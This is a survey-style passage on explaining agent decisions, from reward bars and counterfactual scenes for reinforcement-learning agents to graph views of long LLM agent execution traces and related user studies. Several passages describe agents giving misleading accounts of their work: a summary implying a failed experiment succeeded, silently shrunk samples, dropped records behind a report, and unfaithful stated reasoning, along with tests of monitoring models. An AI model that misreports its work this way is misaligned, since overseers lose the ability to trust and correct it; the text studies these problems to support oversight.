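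Another option is to show the agent's expected rewards (Q-values) along with the example. In one condition of its user study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the video clips with still images of important situations, each beside a bar chart that split the Q-values into their parts. At the fork, the manager could tell from a long bar for collision risk that the robot was avoiding a collision and not, for example, a slow door.

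## Can a diagram show why an agent preferred one action?

A bar chart of Q-values is the most direct way to show a preference, because many agents choose by comparing these numbers. But most agents learn only a single total for each action. If the delivery robot had stored only −41 and −47 at the fork, a chart would show that it preferred the long corridor but not that collisions affected the choice. To chart the reasons, a designer has to build the agent to store a separate value for each one. Alternatively, a diagram can show what would have happened after the rejected action, a scene in which the agent would have chosen differently, or the decision rule itself.

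### Learning the parts separately

Researchers first used reward decomposition to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain choices. The designer divides the reward into types, such as time and collision risk, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type *c*. It then adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

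Learning takes place in three steps, which repeat after every action:

1. The agent receives a separate reward of each type.
2. It finds the next action, a⁺, that has the highest total Q-value in its new situation, s′.
3. It moves each Q_c(s, a) a little towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward it has just received and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The Q-values for all the reward types have to be calculated using the same next action. An earlier method used whichever next action was best for each type. The delivery robot's time estimate would then be based on taking every short cut and its collision estimate on avoiding every crowd, so the sum would describe an impossible future. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with gold bars and a treasure that ends the run. In the square just below the treasure, an agent trained with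 the earlier method kept driving into a wall. Its Q-value for gold was based on fetching the gold next, and its Q-value for treasure was based on still collecting the treasure, so its estimate for hitting the wall counted both rewards.

The corrected method provably learns the right value for every type if the agent can keep a table of all situations and actions and tries them all often enough. The proof doesn't extend to large neural networks, so a designer who uses one still has to check the values.

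### The fewest bars that justify a choice

To compare two actions, the designer subtracts one action's Q-values from the other's and draws a bar for each difference. For the robot, subtracting the short corridor's values from the long corridor's gives bars of −15 for time, +23 for collision risk and −2 for battery.

Anyone can read three bars, but the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and then for the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary:

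1. Add up the disadvantages. For the robot, this gives 15 + 2 = 17.
2. Take the advantages, starting with the largest, until their total is more than 17. Collision risk is enough, at 23.
3. Subtract the smallest advantage in this set from the set's total. Here this gives 23 − 23 = 0.
4. Take the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their total is more than the result of step 3. Time is enough, at 15.

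The chart therefore needs only two bars, collision risk and time. The last two steps are more informative when one advantage isn't enough. Suppose the long corridor were better by only 12 on collision risk, but also by 9 on noise because it avoided a meeting room. Neither advantage alone would outweigh 17, but together they come to 21. Step 3 then gives 21 − 9 = 12, which is less than the 15 for time. The chart would show collision risk, noise and time, and a viewer could see that collision risk alone would not have justified the delay.

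Developers may benefit from these charts more than anyone. In the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, designers add small rewards for things like a low speed to guide the agent while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these extra rewards governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where the researchers had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most. Another version of the agent expected a large positive value from a part of the reward that could only be negative, which they traced to the routine that adjusted the network during training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, later extended the technique to a broad class of learning methods so that designers could find out why training had gone wrong.

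### Who chooses the parts?

The agent's sums determine the length of each bar, but the designer decides what each bar stands for. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had divided collision risk into people (+12) and furniture (+11). The robot would make the same choice with the same total, but the chart would now need both bars to explain it, because neither alone outweighs the disadvantages, which total 17. If the designer had instead combined time and collision risk as "travel cost", the chart would show +8 for travel and −2 for battery. That chart would be correct, but it would hide the trade-off between time and collision risk that the passer-by needed to see.

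Designers also have to decide on decomposition early because, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL*, the agent and its reward function have to be built for it. A company that has bought a robot trained on a single total can't get the bars without retraining at least part of it.

A bar also doesn't show how the agent arrived at its estimate. The 23 for collision risk could come from a real crowd or a misclassified coat stand. One remedy is to give each bar its own saliency map.

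### An experiment with a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this combination on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. In the study's simple strategy game, the agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts and cities, and had to attack one of them. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

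Everyone watched the same 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas, each worth 25 points. One was that the agent tried to maximise its score.

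The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Based on the statistics in the fuller account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the gap appears to have been about 23 points, although scores within the groups varied more than that. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't was significant. The same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.09).

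The reward bars helped some people notice something that was hard to see in the agent's play. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy and would never choose to attack an ally if it could avoid it. Only eight people mentioned this, and all eight had seen the bars. The training method caused it by estimating the value of a policy that sometimes acted at random. Random actions had occasionally hit allies, and the estimates still included those accidents after the random actions had stopped. The bars accurately showed the estimates the agent used, but those estimates included accidents that would no longer happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it estimates the value of what the agent would actually do.

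Predictions were much more mixed:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with no explanation did best, and people with both did worst |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |
| 3, 4 and 7 (an enemy tank on the map) | People with reward bars did better than people without |

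None of the agent's six reward types was for tanks, but many people expected it to defend its allies from the enemy tank. People who saw the bars could work out that forts were worth more. At decision 6, by contrast, people with no explanation could use a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy", while some with both explanations tried to take everything into account and got it wrong.

No group's predictions improved steadily over the 14 decisions. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, and people who saw reward bars reported more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people should be able to call up explanations when they need them. The experiment supports this indirectly, since the best display differed from one decision to the next, but no group could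 choose its explanations.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives better evidence for the bars. In its two user studies, the bars were more useful than clips for identifying an agent's priorities. The clips gave additional help when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

### What would have happened otherwise?

A reward bar is a forecast with no picture of the events behind it. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, instead show the outcome of the rejected action beside the outcome of the chosen one. Their method works in a simulator:

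1. At each step, save the situation and identify the agent's second-best action.
2. Force the agent to take that action, then let it follow its own policy for a few more steps.
3. Return to the saved situation and let the agent continue with its first choice.
4. Show both futures in one video.

In their tests, the agent drove a green car along a motorway, and a red rectangle showed where the car would have been after the other action. Showing every pair of futures would take too long, so they picked the situations where the two ended furthest apart:

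importance = |value of the last situation after the chosen action − value of the last situation after the other action|

Researchers trained three agents that placed different values on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. People watched each agent in four situations and judged which of two things it valued more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation, and in the second, 49 people saw all three kinds.

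| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | Not tested |
| Both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either part alone. It is less clear that either part was useful by itself. Amitai and colleagues describe the results for the separate parts as better than random, but their sample question has only two possible answers, so guessing should get about half right.

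The bar and the video might work better together. Suppose the collision risk of −25 in the short corridor represents a 5% chance of an accident with a penalty of 500. In 19 out of 20 simulations, the delivery robot would drive through the doorway without touching anyone and arrive early. A video of one of these runs would show what the alternative route looked like, but the detour would seem foolish without the bar to show the risk.

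People did not enjoy the combination that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, and one person called it "too confusing". Participants in that study always saw the combination last, so tiredness may have contributed to its low ranking.

Forcing a single action has another drawback, which Amitai and colleagues acknowledge. A car that changes lanes can change back a second later, so both futures may look almost the same. The delivery robot might take one step into the short corridor, then turn round and go the long way. To show the passer-by the alternative they had in mind, the simulator would have to keep the robot in the short corridor all the way to the other end.

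The second-best action can also be a poor alternative to show. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the method for choosing alternatives by a rule of thumb and for requiring a short list of separate actions. A robot that can steer at any angle has no meaningful second choice, because the next best action to turning 30 degrees might be turning 30.1 degrees. The paper looks for counterfactuals suited to continuous actions.

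Showing someone an alternative course of action could also help them correct a failing agent, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *ACTER* (2024) generated varied sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure. Users preferred these explanations, but did not learn to diagnose or correct failures any better with them than with simpler ones.

### The smallest change to a scene

Instead of changing the action and showing what follows, a designer can change the situation and show when the agent would act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for Atari games. Given a frame in which the agent moves left, for example, their program draws a similar frame in which it is supposed to move right. It works as follows:

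1. One network compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Training removes as much information as possible about what the agent would do.
2. A second network learns to redraw the frame from these numbers and the agent's probabilities for each action. Anything in the picture that affects the action now has to come from the probabilities.
3. The program takes a compressed version of the agent's own internal representation, z₀, and looks for a nearby version, z, that makes the desired action a′ more likely.
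4. The second network redraws the frame with the new probabilities.

In step 3, the program looks for the lowest value of:

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − probability of a′)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely.

Olson and colleagues tested the pictures with two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, though one couldn't see its own ship. Thirty people watched videos of both agents playing, and 57% correctly identified the faulty one. After they had studied 20 examples with the changes highlighted, 90% did. Nobody had identified the exact fault from the videos, but 60% did with the pictures. The main clue was that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's pictures.

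Another 30 people saw real frames from the game instead. For each situation, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. Correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, although a drop of this size could be due to chance. A real scene can be a worse explanation than an artificial one because even that many frames often included no close match, so the "changed" frame might have extra enemies or come from a new game.

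Some of the artificial scenes were impossible. In Seaquest, which has only one submarine, the program once drew two, although it had never seen two in training. A viewer can dismiss that picture at once, but an impossible scene that looks plausible could mislead them. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) made generated examples more plausible by adjusting them to resemble situations that were likely under its model.

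A more basic problem is that the agent may not take the intended action when shown the picture. Huber and colleagues fed scenes generated by Olson and colleagues' method back to five agents, which took the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. The method's training had never checked whether the finished picture led to that action. Huber and colleagues' own method groups pictures by action and converts a picture from one group to another, much like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. With this method, the agents took the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases. Both sets of figures may be slightly low, because the agents normally see four successive frames and the researchers had to give them four copies of one picture.

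The pictures were usually wrong, but they still helped many people find the faulty agent. Huber and colleagues suggest this is because the older method is good at leaving unchanged whatever the agent ignores. The ship did not move, which was useful evidence even if the rest of the picture was not.

People also did a harder task with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, whose main priorities were eating blue ghosts, eating power pills and surviving, respectively. On average, people identified the priorities of 0.8 of the three agents without pictures, 1.18 with the older method's pictures and 1.65 with the newer method's. But the pictures didn't help people choose the right agent for scoring points or surviving. That choice also requires knowing which strategy works in the game. People who saw the older method's pictures were less satisfied than people who saw none.

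A designer can remove false pictures by running the agent on each one and discarding those that don't produce the stated action, but this would still leave pictures that are correct but misleading. Suppose four people are standing at the delivery robot's doorway and each adds 6.25 to the cost of the short corridor. Removing one person lowers that cost from 47 to 40.75, just below the long corridor's 41, and the robot changes its route. The picture with the smallest change would erase one person, and a viewer might conclude that the robot was avoiding that person in particular. A picture of an empty doorway would explain the robot's choice better, even though it changes more of the scene.

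According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for learned agents only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games.

### Drawing the rule itself

A decision tree can show the whole policy, whereas bars and scenes explain one decision at a time. Each branching point compares one feature with a cutoff, such as "more than three people at the doorway?", and each end point gives an action. To explain a particular decision, the designer highlights the path that led to it.

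The best-known method for training a tree to imitate a neural network, VIPER, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works in rounds:

1. Run the network and record the situations it meets. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
2. For each situation, record the action that the network would take.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
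4. Draw a new training set in which situations with more at stake appear more often.
5. Train a tree on this set with a standard algorithm.
6. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The tree is in control in the later rounds, so the program collects examples from the places the tree's mistakes lead to, and the next tree can learn what to do there.

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to teams of agents, defines the weight in step 4 as the value of the network's choice minus the lowest Q-value. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the importance measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. The delivery robot's staircase, at 500, would therefore appear about 83 times as often as the fork, at 6. A small tree would be more likely to get the stairs right, though the robot might take some detours.

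VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from an earlier imitation method that ignored Q-values. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compared size with performance and showed that VIPER's trees are not the best possible.

### How much does a readable rule lose?

A small tree loses performance when the right action depends on a combination of features. Suppose the delivery robot carries ordinary, urgent and emergency parcels, which multiply the cost of time by *u* = 1, 2 or 3. With *n* people at the doorway, it should take the long corridor if that costs less:

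35u + 2 + 4 < 20u + 6.25n + 2

This simplifies to 6.25n > 15u + 4. The robot should therefore make the detour for at least four people when the parcel is ordinary, six when it is urgent and eight when it is an emergency.

A tree with the single question "more than three people?" chooses the right corridor for every ordinary parcel. But with an emergency parcel and four people at the doorway, it chooses the long corridor, which has a cost of 111, over the short one, which has a cost of 87. A tree that always chooses correctly needs five branching points: two to identify the kind of parcel, and one for each of the three kinds to check the number of people. If urgency could take any value, no tree of this type would match the rule exactly, because the tree's cutoffs form a staircase and the rule is a sloping line.

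A full tree with five levels of questions has 32 end points, and one with ten levels has 1,024. Few people could grasp the whole policy from the larger tree, but it can still help explain a single detour because each decision follows a path of only ten questions. Even a short path doesn't help if the questions are about individual pixels, so trees suit agents whose inputs already have meanings, such as distances and battery levels.

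Other kinds of diagram suit other rules:

- An equation or a short program can include arithmetic. The inequality above replaces the whole tree, though a passer-by would probably prefer the tree. A program is text, but a designer can draw it as a flowchart.
- A state machine shows an agent's modes as circles and the events that switch between them as arrows. It can represent memory. If the robot waits at the doorway for 20 seconds and then goes round, the scene in front of it may not have changed at all, and a tree based only on that scene would have no way to represent the difference.
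- A behaviour tree, common in games and robotics, arranges tasks by priority. The robot's might put "battery low: go to the charger" first, then "doorway busy: take the long corridor", then "take the short corridor". The software works through the branches in order on every cycle, so a display can light up the active one.

### A copy or the real thing?

A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network shows how the tree chooses, which may differ from how the network chooses. At the fork, both may take the detour for different reasons. If the doorway is usually busy at lunchtime, the tree might check whether it is between noon and one, while the network responds to the people. Their choices would match almost perfectly until a quiet lunchtime, when the tree would still take the detour. An engineer could find the difference by clearing the doorway at noon and running both.

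The difficulty goes away if the tree controls the robot, because the highlighted path is then the actual decision process. The office would have to accept any loss in performance, such as the slow emergency parcels, but an engineer could inspect every end point before the robot left the laboratory. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are readable from the start, compared with 34 that train a readable copy. Of the 54, 12 use rules, 10 use decision trees and three use programs. The largest group, with 20 works, splits a task into subtasks, each with its own policy, though not all of those works aimed at explanation.

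For a robot that works around people, it seems better to put a decision tree in control whenever the tree performs nearly as well as the network. Otherwise, the designer can keep the network in control and use the tree to form hypotheses about the network's decisions, as long as the display labels the tree as an approximation.

Even when a decision tree controls the agent, the tree shows the rule the agent followed but not the purpose behind it. A designer could show that purpose by adding reward bars at the end of the highlighted path.

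## How can people follow software agents that work for hours?

A software agent controlled by a language model leaves an execution trace, which is a log of its steps, tool calls and results, but it has no decision tree to highlight and rarely has Q-values to chart. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 runs of agents that repair software. The average log had 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters. Ordinary prose of that length would take more than 30 hours to read.

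People who review an agent's run often didn't watch it happen. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents almost every day. Their agents worked for a few minutes to more than 19 hours, and most of the interviewees then spent at least another hour making sense of the results. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000.

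Reviewers may also be overconfident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence about the particular problem.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records and so changes what an analysis is about. Suppose the office manager asks a software agent to find out why the delivery robot is often late, and leaves it working overnight. By morning the agent has produced 60 charts and a report in which it blames the lifts. But at step 12 it deleted every trip with no arrival time, and those were the trips on which the robot got stuck. The manager has to find that step to learn that the analysis left those trips out.

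### From a log to a picture

Several research groups now turn execution traces into graphs or trees. The details differ, but the work generally involves some or all of these steps:

1. Parse the log into events. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, describe a system called VibeTrace that stores each event as an action, the agent's state, the output, the time and the resulting state. It recognises 12 kinds of action, such as reading a file, running a command or asking the user a question.
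2. Group the events into phases. For a coding agent, Graphectory Viewer distinguishes between finding the fault, changing the code and checking the change. Running the tests before any change counts as finding the fault, and running them afterwards counts as checking. It also merges repeated actions into one node, so an agent that keeps returning to the same command produces a visible loop.
3. Link each result to the later steps that used it.
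4. Mark the directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out.

The links matter because neighbouring steps in a log may have nothing to do with each other, while a step may depend on something that happened much earlier. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, look for names that appear in both places. They link the output of step *j* to step *i* if:

names(output of j) ∩ references(step i) ≠ ∅, and j < i

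The program looks for names in one step's output, such as file names, web addresses and identifiers, and for references to them in the instructions for a later step. If the manager's agent saved the remaining trips as "trips_clean.csv" at step 12 and opened that file to make a chart at step 85, the program would draw a line between the two steps.

Some links have weaker evidence, such as a column heading that appears in both steps. AgentTrails stores these as candidates, and a language model may then add or adjust links. Reviewers can still tell exact, candidate and model-adjusted links apart, so they know which ones to doubt.

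*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) also labels the links, with terms such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can then start from a conclusion and work backwards. The manager could follow the links from the claim about the lifts to the chart, then to the file, and then to the deletion at step 12.

### The Atlas study

Atlas draws a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent, and the branches show what the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card with the agent's actions, stated reasons and outputs for that turn. Users can also arrange the outputs in six ways, including a timeline, a table and a graph of which experiment tested which hypothesis.

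Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work. For each question, an agent searched the literature, proposed hypotheses and ran computer experiments without supervision. On average, each of the 28 runs took 83.9 minutes and produced 170.4 outputs. About 137 of these were papers the agent had found, and the other 33 or so were its own hypotheses, experiments, findings and reports. The average run also had 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out options.

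Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace, which had a chat panel beside a document viewer. The order varied. The standard workspace held the complete transcript, including the deferred and ruled-out options, and people could ask the agent for summaries or diagrams. They had 20 minutes in each workspace for six tasks, such as finding a decision that they would have made differently. These are the median ratings they gave afterwards:

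| Rating | Atlas | Standard workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Thirteen of the 14 people preferred Atlas overall, and all 14 preferred it for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Eight treated the abandoned branches as a list of ideas to try next. Atlas's advantage was smaller for connecting the agent's work to the research question, where five people rated the workspaces equally. Three people found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace.

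These results are all self-reported. Nobody checked whether participants understood the decisions correctly, and Suh and colleagues say the study doesn't establish any improvement in accuracy or research quality. Participants could probably guess which workspace was new. The runs they reviewed in the standard workspace also had 39 more outputs on average, mostly papers, which may have made that workspace seem more tiring.

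Still, the study is good evidence that layout matters. Both workspaces included the abandoned options, but people struggled to find them in the transcript and could see them easily in the tree.

### Speed and accuracy

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested people with questions and also asked for their opinions. Its interface shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows a feed that visually separates different kinds of action and a timeline of how long each one took.

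Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They viewed one run in AgentGUI and the other in the agent software's ordinary dashboard. Both displays contained the same kinds of information.

People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. They got 93% of answers right with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person who scored 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

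With only eight participants, the researchers could calculate the chance of such a result exactly. If the display made no difference, each participant's two times would have been just as likely to occur the other way round. Swapping or keeping each participant's times gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. Only 6 of these give a time difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023.

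The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. A better layout can therefore help a person who knows what to ask find the answer faster. The manager's problem is harder, because nothing in the morning's report would lead the manager to ask about deleted trips.

### Comparing runs and changing course

A developer may need to compare thousands of runs. Graphectory Viewer reduces the average log of 35,664 lines to a graph of about 35 nodes, and each node still opens the original record. For a whole collection of runs, it draws a Sankey diagram, in which bands connect one phase to the next and wider bands represent more runs. The developer can show only the failed runs and look for how they differ from the successful ones. Jyu and colleagues often saw agents repeat the same searches or checks on difficult tasks without making progress.

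In an experiment by Jyu and colleagues, five people searched sets of 25 runs for ones with particular features. They found 2 of 25 answers (8%) with a text viewer and 21 of 25 (84%) with Graphectory Viewer. The gap is partly due to the experiment's design, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone used the text viewer first, and the tasks suited a visual display. One task was to find a run in which the agent had repeated a command at least 20 times, which a simple counting program could do.

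VibeTrace lets people change a run as well as inspect it. Each action appears as an icon, which is larger if the action took longer and red if it failed. A user can choose any earlier step, give a new instruction and continue from there on a new branch, while the old branch stays visible for comparison. In one case, an agent had built a web application for suggesting meals, but the user didn't like its visual style. The user went back to just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design first. This kept the earlier discussion about features, which a fresh start would have lost.

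Twenty people answered ten questions about what an agent had done or where it had gone wrong, half of them with VibeTrace and half with an ordinary log. With VibeTrace, they were right 95% of the time and took 44.0 seconds, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log. Each question covered only part of a coding session, and the experiment tested how well people read a trace, not how well they intervene. A separate benchmark replaced the user's correction with an automatic hint, so it doesn't show how well people choose the right step to change.

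These four experiments had 47 participants in total, and in each one the researchers tested their own system. The three with right and wrong answers used short runs, excerpts or narrow search tasks, and the one with runs of over an hour relied on opinions. It would be more informative to hide a known bad decision in a long run and count how many people find it. Sun and colleagues have made suitable material for this by changing five behaviours in each of a set of programs without causing the programs' existing tests to fail. In one case, the changed program accepts answers with a similar meaning where the instructions require an exact match. So far they have used this material to test language models that monitor agents, but they have not tested people with it.

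### Recorded events and reported reasons

These pictures combine records copied from the log with structure that a language model builds on top of them. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two and call the added structure an interpretation. A reviewer can rely on the records as evidence of what happened, but the interpretation needs more caution. The agent's own written reasons need at least as much caution as the interpretation, because they can leave out what drove a decision.

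| Part of the picture | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Deleted 212 trips" | The log | Open the record and compare the files |
| A line from step 12 to step 85 | A fixed rule that matches file names | Look for the name in both steps |
| A line with no matching name | A language model's judgement | Look for signs that the later step used the result |
| "Ruled out robot faults: too few cases" | The agent's own words | Compare it with the records, or rerun the decision |

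Suppose the manager finds that last line on an abandoned branch. The manager can follow its link back to step 12 and see that there were few cases because the agent had deleted them. Without the link, the line would sound like a sensible reason.

Something similar happened to one of the six Atlas participants who used the system for about a week. The agent's chat summary gave the participant the impression that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

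A branch labeled "deferred" in the tree shows that the agent wrote the option down, not that it seriously considered it. In Atlas, the agent itself writes the lines that become deferred and ruled-out options. In some phases it is instructed to list two or three deferred options, so it may have written some of the 22 in an average run only to follow that instruction.

A model that draws the graph can also make mistakes. In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent did scientific work and another turned its reports into a graph. Five experts checked seven graphs and judged 98% of the nodes and 96% of the links correct. Some of the wrong links attached a new line of work to the end of an unrelated one, which made independent experiments look like a sequence. A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that a mistake in one experiment had affected the other.

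Designers can avoid this kind of error by using fixed rules instead of a language model, as Sun and colleagues do to build their graphs. In most of their tests, the graphs helped monitoring models identify important decisions and locate the evidence. Fixed rules can still miss a link if the agent copies a number from one step to another without naming its source. The log may also have gaps because the recording program may not capture every tool, so LEDGER marks records that are missing or in an unfamiliar format.

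The developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred displays based on observable actions. A designer could draw recorded events with solid outlines and reported reasons with dashed ones, so that users can tell them apart without opening a node.

### Are these explanations non-verbal?

The layout alone can convey only part of the agent's work. It shows the order of events, the failures, the repetition and which results depend on others. Without any text, the manager could still see that the agent had tried four directions and dropped three. But the manager wouldn't know what the directions were, and no arrangement of shapes could easily show that one of them concerned robot faults.

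*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws separate nodes for a coding agent's thoughts, actions and results. The five researchers who tried it found runs easier to scan than in raw logs, but they wanted more words on the nodes, with short summaries in place of codes such as "T0" and "A0".

A single picture can also depend on words more for some questions than for others. The chain of links shows how the deletion affected the report and needs only a few labels. But the reason the agent abandoned a branch is usually in a sentence on a card. That sentence would explain just as much without the tree, so this part of the explanation is verbal.

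### Does a picture of the steps show why?

A trace graph can explain a result much better than it can explain an agent's choices. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from execution graphs, which show what depended on what. The graph of the manager's run explains why the report never mentions stuck robots, but not why the agent deleted those trips. The agent may have deleted them because an earlier calculation failed on the blank arrival times, or it may always clean its data this way. Two of the people who used Atlas for a week looked for the reasoning behind the branches and found only the sequence of steps.

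An engineer could investigate by restarting the run just before step 12 and changing one thing. Suppose a calculation had failed at step 11 with an error message about blank times. The engineer could restart the agent 20 times with the message and 20 times without it, since a language model's output can vary between runs. If the agent deleted the trips in 18 of the runs with the message and 3 of those without it, the message was probably a major cause. VibeTrace lets users branch from an earlier step, which would make this test convenient, though its designers intended the feature for corrections. The engineer would have to restore the agent's files as well as its conversation, and couldn't undo actions such as sending an email.

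Researchers can also look inside the language model by drawing an attribution graph, which traces how parts of a prompt contribute to the model's next word. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the graph's nodes represent pieces of the prompt, active internal features and candidates for the next word. Weighted arrows show how much each node contributes to another. The method traces a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret, so the graph approximates the original model's computation.

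For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an attribution graph might show features for "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". People usually have to group the features by hand, which takes a long time. Patel, Zhang and Hu used a language model to group them in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), and the model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

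These graphs aren't yet practical for an agent that works for hours. *CodeCircuit* (2026) drew them for a model with 2 billion parameters and skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters, while the average log in Graphectory Viewer's collection is more than 5,000 times that length. *ADAG* (2026), which describes the graphs automatically, mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters and short tasks such as the questions about capitals. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give to users of their commercial models. Each graph covers the choice of only one word, and the command that deleted the trips might contain dozens. A graph for one of those words might show that the error message influenced it, but the engineer would first have to know to look at step 12.

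## Do people understand agents better with or without words?

Most experiments on movement, clips and charts compare one display with another, or with no explanation. They can show that a picture is better than nothing, but someone designing the delivery robot also needs to know whether a plain sentence would work better. A few experiments have compared words with other formats directly. Their results conflict, partly because participants did different tasks.

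### Predicting the next action

Text was by far the most effective form of explanation in Cohen and colleagues' videos of a four-legged robot. Each of the 210 participants watched ten clips of about ten seconds and picked the robot's next action from six answers, such as "Turn Left" or "Let the Pedestrian Go Ahead".

| Signal | Correct predictions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
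| Lights | 58% |
| Audio | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Without a signal from the robot, people scored close to what they would have by guessing, about 17%. Body movement tripled the score. For example, the robot leaned or pointed its arm towards a turn, and crouched or bowed to give way.

The text had a large advantage, though, because the display read "TURNING LEFT" before a left turn, which nearly repeated the correct answer, while people had to interpret a lean. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and on a pavement some people would be behind the robot and might not see it. The movements came from animation principles rather than a planner that searches for the most legible motion, so better ones may be possible. Still, if a robot has only a few possible actions and each has a common name, naming the action will probably be hard to beat.

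Body movement made people much more accurate but less confident. They rated their confidence at about 4.2 out of 7, while people who saw no signal rated theirs at about 4.7, even though they were nearly always wrong. A passer-by might therefore read a robot's lean correctly and still hesitate. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals.

A robot that opens medicine bottles produced a much less flattering result for words. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, chose this task because the crucial part is invisible. A hand that pushes a safety cap down while twisting it looks much like a hand that only twists. The researchers recorded 64 human demonstrations with a glove containing 26 force sensors, and the robot learned two models from them:

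- The action grammar is a branching diagram of the orders in which actions can happen. Some nodes split the task into steps that must all take place. Others offer a choice, with a probability for each branch. One route through the diagram might be grasp, push, twist, pull.
- The force model predicts the next action from what the gripper feels. The gripper gives only three force readings, so the robot can't compare them directly with the glove's. One neural network compresses the person's hand positions and forces into eight numbers, a second converts the robot's readings into the same eight numbers, and a third predicts what the person would have done next.

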